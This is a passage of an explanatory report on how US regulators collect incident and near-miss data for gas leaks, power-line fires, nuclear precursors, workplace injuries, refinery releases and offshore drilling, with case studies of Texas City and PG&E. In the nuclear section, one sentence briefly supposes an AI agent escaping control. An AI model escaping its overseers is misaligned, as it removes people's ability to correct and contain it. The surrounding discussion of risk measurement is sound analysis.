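Palabrica's *PHMSA Gas Pipeline Leak Data* shows that utilities reported repairing 509,763 leaks in 2020, of which 196,317 were hazardous. Corrosion caused about 97,000 leaks and excavation about 82,000, but 92 per cent of the excavation leaks were hazardous, compared with a third of the corrosion leaks. A utility could therefore reduce its total leaks and still become more dangerous if excavation damage increased.

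Palabrica, who works at PHMSA, also notes that the reports give no volumes for leaks that do not qualify as incidents, and that they omit deliberate releases, leaks the company has neither repaired nor scheduled for repair, and non-hazardous leaks that a worker can stop by tightening or lubricating a part. A utility that leaves hundreds of minor leaks unrepaired could therefore have a better published record than one that repairs them.

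### A worked rate for Washington Gas

Washington Gas serves about 165,000 customers in the District of Columbia. The District's utility regulator publishes the leak figures that the company sends to PHMSA in DCPSC's *A report of trends, monitoring, and mitigation efforts on WGL's natural gas distribution pipeline system* (2026). In 2025 the company reported 945 leaks on its mains there, and it had about 1,211 miles of main at the end of the year. Its rate was therefore:

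**945 leaks ÷ 1,211 miles × 1,000 = 780 leaks per 1,000 miles of main**

Palabrica gives 111,120 leaks repaired nationwide in 2020 on about 1.3 million miles of main, or roughly 85 per 1,000 miles. The closest year in the regulator's table is 2021.

| | Leaks per 1,000 miles of main | Hazardous leaks per 1,000 miles of main |
|---|---|---|
| All US gas utilities, 2020 | 85 | 28 |
| Washington Gas in the District, 2021 | 540 | 370 |
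| Washington Gas in the District, 2025 | 780 | 390 |

In 2021 Washington Gas's leak rate was about six times the national rate for all leaks and 13 times the national rate for hazardous ones. Differences this large are not due to chance, but they don't prove that the company is badly run. Old cities have different pipes from new suburbs, and the national average includes many suburbs. The annual form gives the material and age of each company's pipes, so an outsider can compare Washington Gas with utilities that have similar systems.

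Failures of pipes, welds or joints caused 54.7 per cent of the company's main leaks in the District between 2019 and 2025, compared with 13 per cent nationally in 2020. Excavation damage, which often involves other companies' digging, caused only 5.8 per cent of the District's leaks, so careless builders are not the main explanation.

Total leaks on mains and service lines rose by 21 per cent in 2025, from 1,236 to 1,499, although hazardous leaks fell slightly, from 970 to 951. Non-hazardous leaks on mains more than doubled, from 216 to 477. The regulator did not say whether the overall increase was temporary or the start of a trend.

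An increase like this has at least two harmless explanations. The regulator had approved a pilot programme for vehicle-mounted leak detectors, which may have found more small leaks. The federal form also counts leaks in the year the company repairs them, so clearing a backlog raises the total. An outsider could check both explanations against the more detailed quarterly leak reports that the company sends the District's regulator, if they can obtain them.

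The District of Columbia's consumer advocate, an independent public agency, has already used leak counts to challenge Washington Gas. According to WTOP's *DC Public Service Commission to investigate Washington Gas leaks* (2024), the advocate petitioned the regulator after finding a significant increase in the most severe leaks between 2014 and 2022. The company reported 689 of them in 2014. For 2022, the regulator's table lists 969 hazardous leaks, a category with almost the same definition. In 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into how Washington Gas detects and handles leaks.

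PHMSA publishes leaks per 1,000 miles on a public dashboard, so most outsiders would not have to do this arithmetic themselves. State regulators make similar comparisons. Pennsylvania PUC's *2025 Safety Seminar* (2025) compared six large gas utilities. Most of its charts labeled them A to F, but the chart of hazardous leaks repaired per 1,000 miles of main named all six.

The Pennsylvania regulator also had trouble collecting a separate set of records on plastic pipe failures. It asked for the first year's data in March 2009, but company mergers and incompatible formats delayed the work by about seven years. Even when utilities supplied data, they sometimes left out details that would explain the failures. Of roughly 19,400 leaks that the six utilities reported between 2016 and 2024, 15.6 per cent had no installation date. For failures reported since 2020, a third of the entries left the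 type of fitting blank.

### Changes to the pipeline rules in 2025 and 2026

The damage threshold for gas incidents was $50,000 until 2021, when PHMSA raised it to $122,000 and began adjusting it each year for the rise in average consumer prices. It had reached $149,700 by early 2026, before the July increase to $153,600. A gas leak that did $100,000 of damage would have been reportable in 2020 but would no longer be reportable for the damage alone.

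On 1 July 2025 PHMSA issued a rule that would have linked the liquid threshold to inflation too. PHMSA withdrew it after adverse comments, then proposed a revised version in April 2026. PHMSA's *Property Damage Definition for Reporting Incidents on Gas Pipelines* (2026) would raise the liquid threshold from $50,000 to $149,700. It would also let both gas and liquid operators exclude the cost of permits and of removing undamaged pavement to reach the pipe when deciding whether an event is reportable.

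The Pipeline Safety Trust, a safety charity, and the Environmental Defense Fund had objected to the 2025 version. They argued that fewer reports would make the database less useful for finding trends and weaken public oversight. PHMSA replied that a fixed dollar threshold also distorts trends, because inflation gradually makes smaller events reportable. It estimated that the change would remove about five of more than 370 reports a year, with an average release of less than four gallons, and save operators a total of $5,235 a year.

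PHMSA is right about inflation, and little data on liquid spills would be lost because the five-gallon criterion would still apply. But 370 is the usual annual number of liquid accidents, so the estimate appears to leave out gas. Gas operators have no comparable criterion for small releases, and city utilities often have to break up streets to reach a leak. Excluding paving costs could therefore remove a larger share of their incidents. The savings are also so small that they are a weak argument for the change.

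The liquid threshold was still $50,000 in mid-August 2026. Other changes that year mostly concerned how operators file. Since 3 August they have had to give immediate notice by telephone, and they can no longer fax reports of safety-related conditions. Hainline and colleagues also describe a proposal to move the annual deadline for gas reports from 15 March to 15 June. The change would not remove any data, but outsiders might wait three months longer for it.

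### Blackouts and power-line fires

Electric utilities and grid operators must send the Department of Energy a form called DOE-417 after certain disturbances. They have one hour to report the most urgent, such as a physical or cyber attack that interrupts supply, or an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for more than 15 minutes. They have six hours to report others, including a power cut that affects more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer. Some attacks are reportable even if they don't interrupt supply, because they could have affected the grid.

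The Department publishes a yearly list of these events with the date, area affected, type of event and number of customers who lost power. The list does not name the utility, although the area often makes it easy to guess. The customer threshold makes large utilities look worse, because a storm that cuts off one in twenty customers of a utility with 2 million meets the threshold, while a storm that cuts off every customer of a utility with 40,000 does not.

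California's rule on fires is closer to the pipeline system. Since 2014 the California Public Utilities Commission has required the state's large private electric utilities to report fires associated with their equipment. A utility must report any such fire it learns of that spreads by itself to something other than electrical or communication equipment and travels more than one metre from where it started. A small roadside grass fire can meet these criteria even if no one is hurt and nothing valuable is damaged.

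The utilities submit these records every year, and the Commission publishes them by company. Each record gives the time and place of the fire, its approximate size, the voltage of the line and the suspected cause, such as a fallen branch or a broken conductor. Dividing the number of fires by a company's miles of power line gives a rate like the one for gas leaks. PG&E, the largest utility, was reporting hundreds of fires every year before one of its lines started the Camp Fire in 2018.

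An ignition rate counts all these fires equally. A spark that lands in wet grass in January and one that lands in dry brush during an October windstorm each add one to the total, though the second is far more likely to destroy a town. Weather also changes the count from year to year, even when maintenance stays the same. An outsider can partly adjust for this by looking only at fires on days of high fire risk, but there are fewer of them, so the rate is noisier.

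### Nuclear event notices

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also estimates how dangerous individual events were, starting from two sets of compulsory reports. Under section 50.72 of title 10, as it stood in early 2025, a plant had to notify the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of its protection system unexpectedly shutting down a running reactor, and within eight hours of finding that a main safety barrier was seriously degraded.

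Section 50.73 required plants to submit a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. Both sections covered conditions that could have stopped a safety system, such as emergency pumps, from doing its job, even if the system was not needed at the time. The NRC publishes the notices and written reports under the plant's name.

### From an event to a probability

In 1979 the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to analyse such events. Its method comes from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report that traced how combinations of failures could lead to a nuclear accident. Ortega cites the study's upper estimate for the worst case, about 3,000 deaths soon after the accident. The programme focuses on an earlier point in the sequence, core damage, which occurs when the fuel overheats badly enough to begin failing.

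Analysts screen the reports and run the more serious events through a computer model of the plant. The model lists what could start an accident, which equipment and actions could stop it, and how often each of these fails. For an event such as a power cut, the analysts treat the failures that occurred as certain and assume that whatever worked might have failed. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, the chance that an event with the same failures would have damaged the core.

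Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. The other generator works and nobody is hurt. If the second generator had a 4 per cent chance of failing, and the crew would then have had a 10 per cent chance of failing to restore power in time, the calculation is:

**0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 4 in 1,000**

If both generators had started, both would have had to fail in the alternative history. With independent failures, the probability would be 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.10, or about 1.6 in 10,000. The one failed generator therefore made the same storm 25 times as dangerous. Real models include many more sequences and allow for shared causes, such as contaminated fuel, that could stop both generators.

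Many faults are discovered before anything calls on the broken equipment. For these, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted:

**increase in probability = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted**

If a broken pump raises the annual risk from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 and stays broken for a tenth of a year, it adds a risk of 4 in 1,000,000. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if its probability is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and as a "significant precursor" if it is at least 1 in 1,000. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of precursor, because a fault that leaves enough working backups falls below the lower cut-off.

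The best-known significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found a hole in the steel beside it. Acidic cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Less than half an inch of stainless steel lining was left to contain the pressure in the reactor, but it held and there was no accident.

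The analysts judged how close the plant had come to core damage by estimating the chance that the lining would burst and the chance that emergency cooling would then fail. Other faults at the plant made a cooling failure more likely. Debris could have blocked the screens through which the cooling system would recirculate water and damaged its high-pressure pumps. The NRC put the combined increase in the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, six times the cut-off for a significant precursor.

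The NRC identified no other event with a conditional probability of core damage above 1 in 1,000 in the following two decades. The closest was in August 2020, when a windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The emergency generators worked, but the NRC estimated the probability at about 8 in 10,000. In a plain list of events, this would count the same as a brief pump failure with a probability of core damage hundreds of times lower.

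These numbers depend on knowing how an accident would unfold. Engineers know which systems have to fail before a reactor core overheats, and decades of tests and repairs provide failure rates for pumps, valves and generators. AI developers have no comparable model, so they cannot yet calculate a conditional probability of catastrophe for an escaped agent. Even for reactors the estimates are uncertain, especially when the fault is new. Engineers had almost no experience of a reactor relying on its lining to hold in the pressure, for example, though they had plenty of experience with diesel generators failing to start.

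The calculation also cannot begin until someone finds and reports the fault. The corrosion at Davis-Besse had been growing for years, and the plant's operator later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the vessel head.

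## Workplaces, refineries and offshore rigs, 1971 to 2026

The NRC stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and they still missed the hole at Davis-Besse. OSHA is far less likely to find problems itself. It oversees about 8 million workplaces, and with its state partners it carried out about 71,000 inspections a year between 2017 and 2021, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), an audit of warehouse safety. Most of what OSHA knows about injuries therefore comes from employers.

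### The injury log

OSHA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics have run a national system of injury records since 1971. Employers must log any work-related injury or illness that causes death, unconsciousness, time off work, lighter duties or a job transfer, or that needs more than first aid. OSHA's *29 CFR part 1904, Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer workers and some industries.

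For decades, employers mainly had to record injuries, and most logs stayed in their offices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 200,000 employers and publishes injury rates by industry, but it promises them confidentiality, so it cannot tell even OSHA which company reported which injuries.

OSHA began collecting the log's annual summary, Form 300A, electronically with the figures for 2016. Workplaces with 20 to 249 employees must file it if they are in certain high-hazard industries, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Those with 100 or more employees in designated industries must also file details of each case. OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* contains each workplace's summaries, most recently for 2025. The 2024 release contained 370,000 summaries and partial data from more than 732,000 case records, according to Safety+Health's *Now available from OSHA*.

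The summary includes the hours that employees worked, so the count and its denominator come on one form:

**injury rate = recorded cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked**

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a warehouse with 60 cases in 1.5 million hours has a rate of 8 cases per 100 full-time workers. An outsider can compare that rate with the 2021 average of 5.5 for all warehouses.

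The filing duty was still in force in December 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online* (2026) gives 2 March 2027 as the next deadline for employers in Michigan.

The inspector general estimated that an average of 59 per cent of establishments failed to file their summaries between 2016 and 2020. OSHA could not tell which workplaces had to file, so the exact rate is unknown. Among online retailers the figure was 46 per cent. OSHA had inspected 67 Amazon sites in that category, each with at least 250 workers, and none had submitted data.

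Employers have a reason not to file, because OSHA uses the summaries to choose workplaces for inspection. They also risk little by not filing, because OSHA has six months to issue a citation and spent the first three or four waiting to send reminder postcards. The postcards went to about one in twenty of the workplaces that might have broken the rule. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that the inspector general repeated the 59 per cent figure in November 2026. The data still ended in 2020, so filing may have improved since then.

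Some of the summaries that employers do submit are hard to believe. In the data for fiscal 2020, auditors found 195 warehouses and online retailers with at least 100 employees that reported no injuries or illnesses for the year. The largest had 1,935 employees. At that year's average rate, a warehouse with 100 full-time workers would have about five cases, and less than a 1 per cent chance of having none. A few very safe warehouses might have had none, but OSHA had not audited the accuracy of its injury data since 2009.

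### Deaths and severe injuries

The eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* requires employers to report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours. They must report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24 hours, instead of waiting for the annual summary. Each deadline runs from when the employer learns that the incident happened and that work caused it.

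A severed fingertip counts as an amputation even if the worker loses no bone. The employer need not report a crushed hand if the hospital treats it and sends the worker home, because hospitalization is reportable only when the worker is formally admitted for care or treatment. The employer must log, but need not report, an admission more than 24 hours after the accident or a death more than 30 days after it. Most crashes on public roads are also exempt from reporting, as are near misses, such as a steel beam landing where a crew was standing a minute earlier.

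Until 2015, employers had to report only deaths and accidents that hospitalized at least three workers, according to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*. A broader rule then took effect and produced 10,388 severe injury reports in its first year. Michaels (2016), then head of OSHA, reviewed them in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program*. OSHA publishes these reports with the employer's name, but they come only from states where federal OSHA enforces the rules.

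The reports quickly proved useful. OSHA's Atlanta office noticed that workers in supermarket delis and restaurants were repeatedly losing fingertips in food slicers, and it sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. Within six weeks at one food plant in Georgia, a worker lost a finger, another lost a hand and a third went to hospital with burns and cuts. OSHA would not have heard about any of these injuries under the old rule.

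### How many severe injuries go unreported

Michaels also estimated that employers were not reporting "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries. The review based this partly on state workers' compensation claims but did not show the calculation. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) repeated the estimate, so the two reports are not separate evidence for it.

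The auditors cited one independent check. Massachusetts health officials checked the 120 most serious amputations in the state's compensation records and found that employers had reported 38 of them, or 32 per cent, to OSHA.

A larger study, *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*, by Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, compared employers' reports with records from all 134 hospitals in Michigan for 2016 to 2018, matching cases by the worker's name, the employer, the date and the type of amputation. Employers had reported 575 amputations and hospitals 1,153, with 362 reported by both. Employers had therefore reported 42 per cent of the 1,366 amputations identified.

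But some amputations were probably on neither list. Employers had reported 362 of the 1,153 that hospitals knew about, or 31.4 per cent. If they also reported 31.4 per cent of those that the hospitals missed, then:

**total amputations = 575 ÷ 0.314 ≈ 1,831**

This implies that 465 amputations were on neither list. The researchers' statistical model gave the same estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 370 to 561. On that estimate, employers reported less than a third of amputations, almost the same share as in Massachusetts. The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But a bad injury at a big factory is probably more likely to be on both, in which case the true total would be higher and the reported share lower.

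Reporting did not significantly improve over the three years, and it varied greatly with the size of the employer. Employers with ten or fewer workers reported 18 per cent of the amputations found, and those with 250 or more reported 68 per cent. If a large company and a group of small ones were equally dangerous, the large company would appear almost four times as dangerous in OSHA's published reports. An investor's comparison of two large manufacturers would be more reliable, though about a third of cases would still be missing on average.

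Employers' incentives are nearly the reverse of those for pilots, who may avoid a suspension by reporting to NASA. An employer who reported an amputation in 2015 had a 58 per cent chance of an inspection. The basic penalty for failing to report was $1,000 until 2016, when OSHA raised it to as much as $7,000, and many employers who reported late paid nothing. In a sample of 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers reported between two and 47 days after the event, the inspector general found 17 cases in which OSHA should have imposed a penalty but had not. Ignorance of the rule matters too, and Michaels thought many small firms had never heard of it.

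### Near misses that chemical plants must investigate

Injury records are a poor guide to a refinery's explosion risk because most entries are falls, strains and cuts. In 1992, OSHA issued a process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, that addresses explosions and toxic releases at plants holding large amounts of flammable or highly hazardous chemicals.

Paragraph (m) requires the employer to investigate every incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. The rule defines a catastrophic release as a major uncontrolled emission, fire or explosion that seriously endangers workers. The duty therefore covers near misses, including dangerous failures that no regulator anticipated. The NTSB's rule instead lists particular kinds of event, such as a landing on a taxiway.

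Suppose a level gauge sticks and a tank of petrol components fills to within a few inches of the top before an operator notices and closes the valve. Even though nothing spills, the company must start an investigation within 48 hours. The team must include someone who knows the process and, if a contractor's work was involved, an employee of the contractor. It must write a report that describes the event, the factors that contributed to it and what the company should change. The company must then resolve each recommendation, document what it did, and go through the findings with the workers whose jobs they affect. It must keep the report for five years.

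The company does not have to send the report to anyone. OSHA can read it during an inspection, and the Chemical Safety Board or a court may obtain it after an accident. Until then, people who live beside the refinery cannot find out what nearly happened there or how many investigations the company carried out that year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires many of the same plants to file a five-year accident history, but the history covers only accidents that caused harm or forced people to evacuate or shelter.

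The employer also decides which incidents "could reasonably" have become catastrophes. A cautious refinery might open forty investigations a year while a careless one opens four. If OSHA published the totals, the cautious refinery would look ten times worse. Publishing them would work better with a narrower definition that left companies less room for judgement.

### The four tiers of API RP 754

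The oil industry wrote such definitions itself. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the Chemical Safety Board urged API to develop indicators of process safety, and in 2010 API published Recommended Practice 754. The document, which applies to refineries and petrochemical plants, sorts events and conditions into four tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Examples | Who sees the figures |
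|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A leak that forces an official evacuation, keeps an injured worker off the job or starts a fire costing at least $100,000 | The public, if the company follows the standard |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak that starts a fire costing at least $2,500, or injures a worker who needs more than first aid | The public, if the company follows the standard |
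| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure above the safe limit, an emergency shutdown, a pipe wall that fails inspection | Mainly the company and its workers |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operation and management | Overdue inspections, incomplete training | Mainly the company and its workers |

A release can also qualify for tier 1 or 2 by size alone, with lower thresholds for more dangerous substances. If a refinery releases enough flammable gas within an hour, the release counts in tier 1 even if the wind carries the gas away harmlessly. The published tiers therefore include some near misses. The overfilled tank with the stuck gauge would normally be in tier 3 because nothing escaped.

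Companies such as BP and Shell publish their tier 1 and tier 2 totals every year. The standard also sets a rate, which uses the same 200,000 hours as OSHA's:

**tier 1 rate = tier 1 events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked by employees and contractors**

A refinery with three tier 1 events in 4 million hours has a rate of 0.15 per 200,000 hours worked. Hours worked are a sensible denominator for falls from ladders but a questionable one for explosions, because the chance of an explosion depends more on how much hazardous material the plant processes and the condition of its equipment. A long maintenance shutdown brings in hundreds of contractors, and their hours would lower the rate even if the number of releases did not change.

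Company totals also combine refineries in different countries, which can hide a bad year at one of them. The standard asks each site to share its own figures with workers and the local community, but that does not replace a national database. No regulator collects or checks the figures for the four tiers. The standard is voluntary, and the United Steelworkers, which represents many refinery workers, withdrew from API's drafting committee in 2009, before the standard was finished.

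An analyst looking for early warning would probably want tier 3 events most, because they are much more common than fires and occur before anything has escaped. They are also the easiest to manipulate, since a site can choose its own safe limits and so influence how often it exceeds them. API had a fair reason to keep them out of comparisons between companies, but leaving them out deprives outsiders of the earliest signals.

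### The Chemical Safety Board's reporting rule

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 and told it to require companies to report accidental releases. The board opened in 1998. In 2009 it asked for comments on a possible reporting rule but did not issue one. It relied instead on news coverage and calls to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills.

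Four plaintiffs, including the environmental group Air Alliance Houston, sued the board in 2017. In February 2019 a federal judge ruled that the board had unlawfully delayed issuing a reporting rule and gave it 12 months to do so. Companies have had to report since 23 March 2020, almost thirty years after Congress asked for the requirement.

The rule, Part 1604 of title 40, covers accidental releases into the outside air from fixed sites such as refineries and factories. The owner or operator must report within eight hours any release that causes a death, an injury serious enough for hospital admission, or at least $1 million of property damage. A company that has already called the National Response Center need only forward the reference number, within 30 minutes of getting it. The report gives the chemical's name, the location, the number of people hurt and a rough estimate of the damage.

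These thresholds exclude nearly all near misses. If a refinery releases a flammable cloud that drifts across a main road without igniting, the rule does not require a report to the board. The board also has to rely on the EPA to enforce the rule. According to Chemical Safety Board guidance, the database may include events that companies failed to report on time.

At first the public could not see the reports. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes Chemical Accident Reporting Data* (2022) says the Chemical Safety Board first published the database on 20 May 2022. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board to offer more details on serious chemical releases* gives July, but May is probably right because Chemical Facility Security News quoted the board's notice within days. The database lists the facility, location and date of each chemical release, and whether it caused a death, a serious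 injury or substantial damage. The board updates it quarterly.

In January 2025, the Chemical Safety Board began adding descriptions and probable causes, starting with 26 releases (*CSB Announces New Safety Product*, 2025).

| Volume | Releases | Deaths | Serious injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, January 2025 | 26 | 5 | | |
| 2, March 2025 | 25 | 7 | 23 | about $1 billion |
| 3, July 2025 | 30 | 2 | 25 | about $1.8 billion |
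| 4 | 13 | 2 | 10 | more than $1 billion |

The figures for volumes 2 and 3 come from announcements by the Chemical Safety Board (2025), and those for volume 4 from Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board issues new set of chemical release reports*. The damage totals cannot be used to judge a trend because a few disasters dominate them. In volume 3, one incident in Oklahoma and one in Maine together caused 71 per cent of the damage, or $1.28 billion.

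The four volumes describe 94 releases. The board received almost half that many reports, 46, in a single three-month period, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. A board official called that an all-time high, but the previous three-month peak was no more than 42, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of four.

The summaries also rest on the companies' own investigations rather than the board's, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes 3rd Volume of Reported Incident Summaries* (2025) points out. They contain no recommendations. But they give outsiders the plant, date and probable cause of releases that the board would never have had the staff to investigate. The process safety investigation reports would supply much the same information about near misses if companies had to file them.

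### The board's position in December 2026

President Trump has repeatedly tried to abolish the board. The proposed budget for fiscal 2026 would have had it "permanently cancelled" by 30 September 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*. Congress instead gave it $14 million, $400,000 less than the year before, in a bill that Trump signed on 23 January 2026. The law firm King & Spalding wrote in *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026) that it expected the board to continue its main work.

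The administration tried again to defund the Chemical Safety Board for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* asks for $0. In May, while it was investigating a chemical disaster at a mill in Longview, Washington, OPB (2026) described the proposal as the sixth attempt to defund the board since 2017. On 3 June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill by 35 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give the board $8 million, a cut of 43 per cent, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats.

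Congress had not finished that bill or the other annual spending bills by the end of November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that a temporary law was funding federal agencies until 11 December and that legislators expected to pass another. So in early December the board still existed and companies still had to report to it, but it had no full-year budget. A budget of zero would leave nobody at the board to receive or publish the reports, although it would not by itself repeal the duty to file them.

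The administration argues that the board duplicates work that the EPA and OSHA could do. The reporting requirements do partly overlap, since a release that kills a worker must be reported to both OSHA and the board. But the board's rule, unlike OSHA's, also requires a report of an explosion that causes $5 million of damage and hurts nobody. The industry seems to see some value in the board too. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, said it was lobbying to keep it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

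### Offshore oil

OSHA's process safety rule does not apply to oil and gas drilling. In federal waters, companies report incidents to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which the government set up in 2011 after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The bureau's list of reportable events, in section 250.188 of title 30, is much broader than the Chemical Safety Board's.

As the rule stood in early 2025, an operator had to notify the Bureau immediately of any death, fire, explosion or loss of well control. The same applied to any injury that required evacuating someone from the platform, any crane incident, and anything that damaged or disabled safety equipment. The operator had 15 days to report less urgent events in writing, including gas leaks that triggered a shutdown and any occasion when the crew had to gather for evacuation for reasons other than a drill or the weather.

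Several of these are near misses. An operator must report a gas leak on a platform even if the sensors shut down the equipment and the crew goes back to work an hour later. A refinery on shore with the same leak might only have to write an investigation report and keep it on file. The Bureau publishes annual totals by type of incident and names the operator in its investigation reports, but it does not investigate every event in the same depth.

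The Bureau also wanted reports of problems below these thresholds, so it arranged for the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal agency with no power over oil companies, to run a confidential reporting system called SafeOCS. The system opened in 2015 and lets workers and companies report near misses. Like NASA's system for pilots, it keeps the reports away from the regulator that could punish the people who wrote them. A federal statistics law prohibits the agency from releasing anything that identifies a reporter, and agency employees who deliberately break the law can face up to five years in prison.

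SafeOCS does not offer the penalty waiver that pilots get, so offshore workers have less to gain from reporting to it. Anonymity is also harder to guarantee offshore, because at most a few dozen rigs are drilling in American waters at once, compared with thousands of airliners in the air. People in the industry could recognise a rig from a detailed account of an unusual failure.

In 2016 SafeOCS also began collecting mandatory reports. New rules required operators to report failures of certain safety equipment and investigate the causes. This equipment included blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that seal a well if oil or gas starts to escape. Like an airliner's faulty hydraulics, these failures are precursors, and operators find many of them during tests, before anyone needs the equipment.

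The published reports on these failures show which components fail, why they fail and how the failure rate changes with the number of days that blowout preventers are in use. Days in use is a better denominator than most industries provide. But the confidentiality law protects the companies too, so the reports do not name them and include a company's failed blowout preventer test only in the industry total. The FAA's database, by contrast, names an airline that has to replace a corroded part.

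## What the counts showed before disasters, 2005 to 2025

Published counts of precursors are useful to outsiders only if they look unusual before a disaster. Four cases between 2005 and 2025 allow a rough check: a refinery explosion, a wildfire, two crashes of the same type of airliner, and a midair collision. The sample is biased because all four ended in disaster, and investigators don't examine refineries that had the same counts but no explosion. These cases can therefore show whether there was a warning, but not how often such warnings are false alarms.

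### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled it. Liquid similar to petrol overflowed into a blowdown drum whose stack opened directly to the air, and the vapour exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, and that all the dead were in or near work trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

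Flammable vapour had already escaped from the same drum in eight serious releases between 1994 and 2004. Two caught fire, and the other six formed clouds near the ground that did not ignite. Outsiders had no list of these releases. The federal process safety rule required BP to investigate releases that could have become catastrophes, but not to send anyone the findings.

BP's managers paid more attention to the injury rate, which was improving. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, studied all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were safe, Izundu reported. The panel's consultants also found overdue equipment tests and a failure to learn from near misses at all five sites, according to ISHN's *Report details safety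 shortcomings at BP refineries*.

OSHA also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on workplaces where they were high. It carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, even though workers had died in accidents there since 1985 (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

Even with a complete record of every sprain and fall at Texas City, an outsider would still have concluded that the refinery was getting safer. A public list of eight releases from one drum in about ten years would have been much harder to misread, even without a denominator to calculate a rate, because six of them needed only a spark to explode.

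### PG&E before the Camp Fire

California's fire-reporting rule gave outsiders better data on PG&E. Between June 2014 and the end of 2017, the company reported 1,552 fires, according to The Press Democrat's *California utility equipment sparked more than 2,000 fires in over three years*. Southern California Edison reported 347 and San Diego Gas & Electric 115.

California Local reports 10 fires per 100,000 customers for PG&E, two for Edison and three for San Diego. Some of the gap between PG&E and Edison comes from geography, because PG&E serves more forest and countryside and needs more line to reach each customer. Comparing fires per mile of line would be fairer and would probably narrow the gap.

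At least some of this information was public before the Camp Fire. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) listed fire data for 2014 to 2016 on its page *October 2017 Wildfires*, where the other documents run to July 2018. The Sacramento Bee compared the utilities using the regulator's data and found that PG&E's lines had started far more fires than other companies' lines. Consumer Watchdog's *California's Largest Utility Provider's Role In Wildfires Is Under Scrutiny*, which describes this analysis, is undated but probably predates the Camp Fire, since it quotes PG&E as still waiting for the state's reports on the 2017 fires.

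The comparison between companies gave a warning, but PG&E's own monthly count did not rise before the disaster. Its 1,552 fires over 43 months averaged 36 a month. KTVU's *PG&E likely sparked nearly 2,000 CA fires, 30% involved equipment failure* used a public records request to get figures that included 2018, and the average was still 36 a month.

The Press Democrat found that the data also omitted many of the most destructive recent fires, because utilities hesitated to link their equipment to expensive fires before the state finished investigating. Most of the recorded fires burned less than 10 acres, but small fires are still relevant because weather and terrain largely determine which of them become large. According to CPUC's *Wildfire and Wildfire Safety*, utility equipment has caused less than 10 per cent of California's reported wildfires, but power lines have caused about half of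 the most destructive ones.

In November 2018 a worn hook broke on an old high-voltage PG&E line near the town of Paradise. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people, and PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter. The fire records had shown that PG&E's equipment was a fire risk, but not that this line was. Most of the reported fires began on lower-voltage local lines, often when a tree or branch touched a wire, so counting them was little help in finding worn hooks on transmission towers.

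The regulator used the data. The head of its safety division told The Press Democrat that staff studied the records to learn what caused fires, and in July 2018 the Commission strengthened the rules on warning the public before utilities cut power to prevent fires. PG&E spent that year assuring investors and politicians that it was getting the danger under control, according to ProgramBusiness' *PG&E Sparked at Least 1,500 California Fires, Now the Utility Faces Collapse*. An investor who had compared the three utilities had reason to doubt those assurances.

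### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

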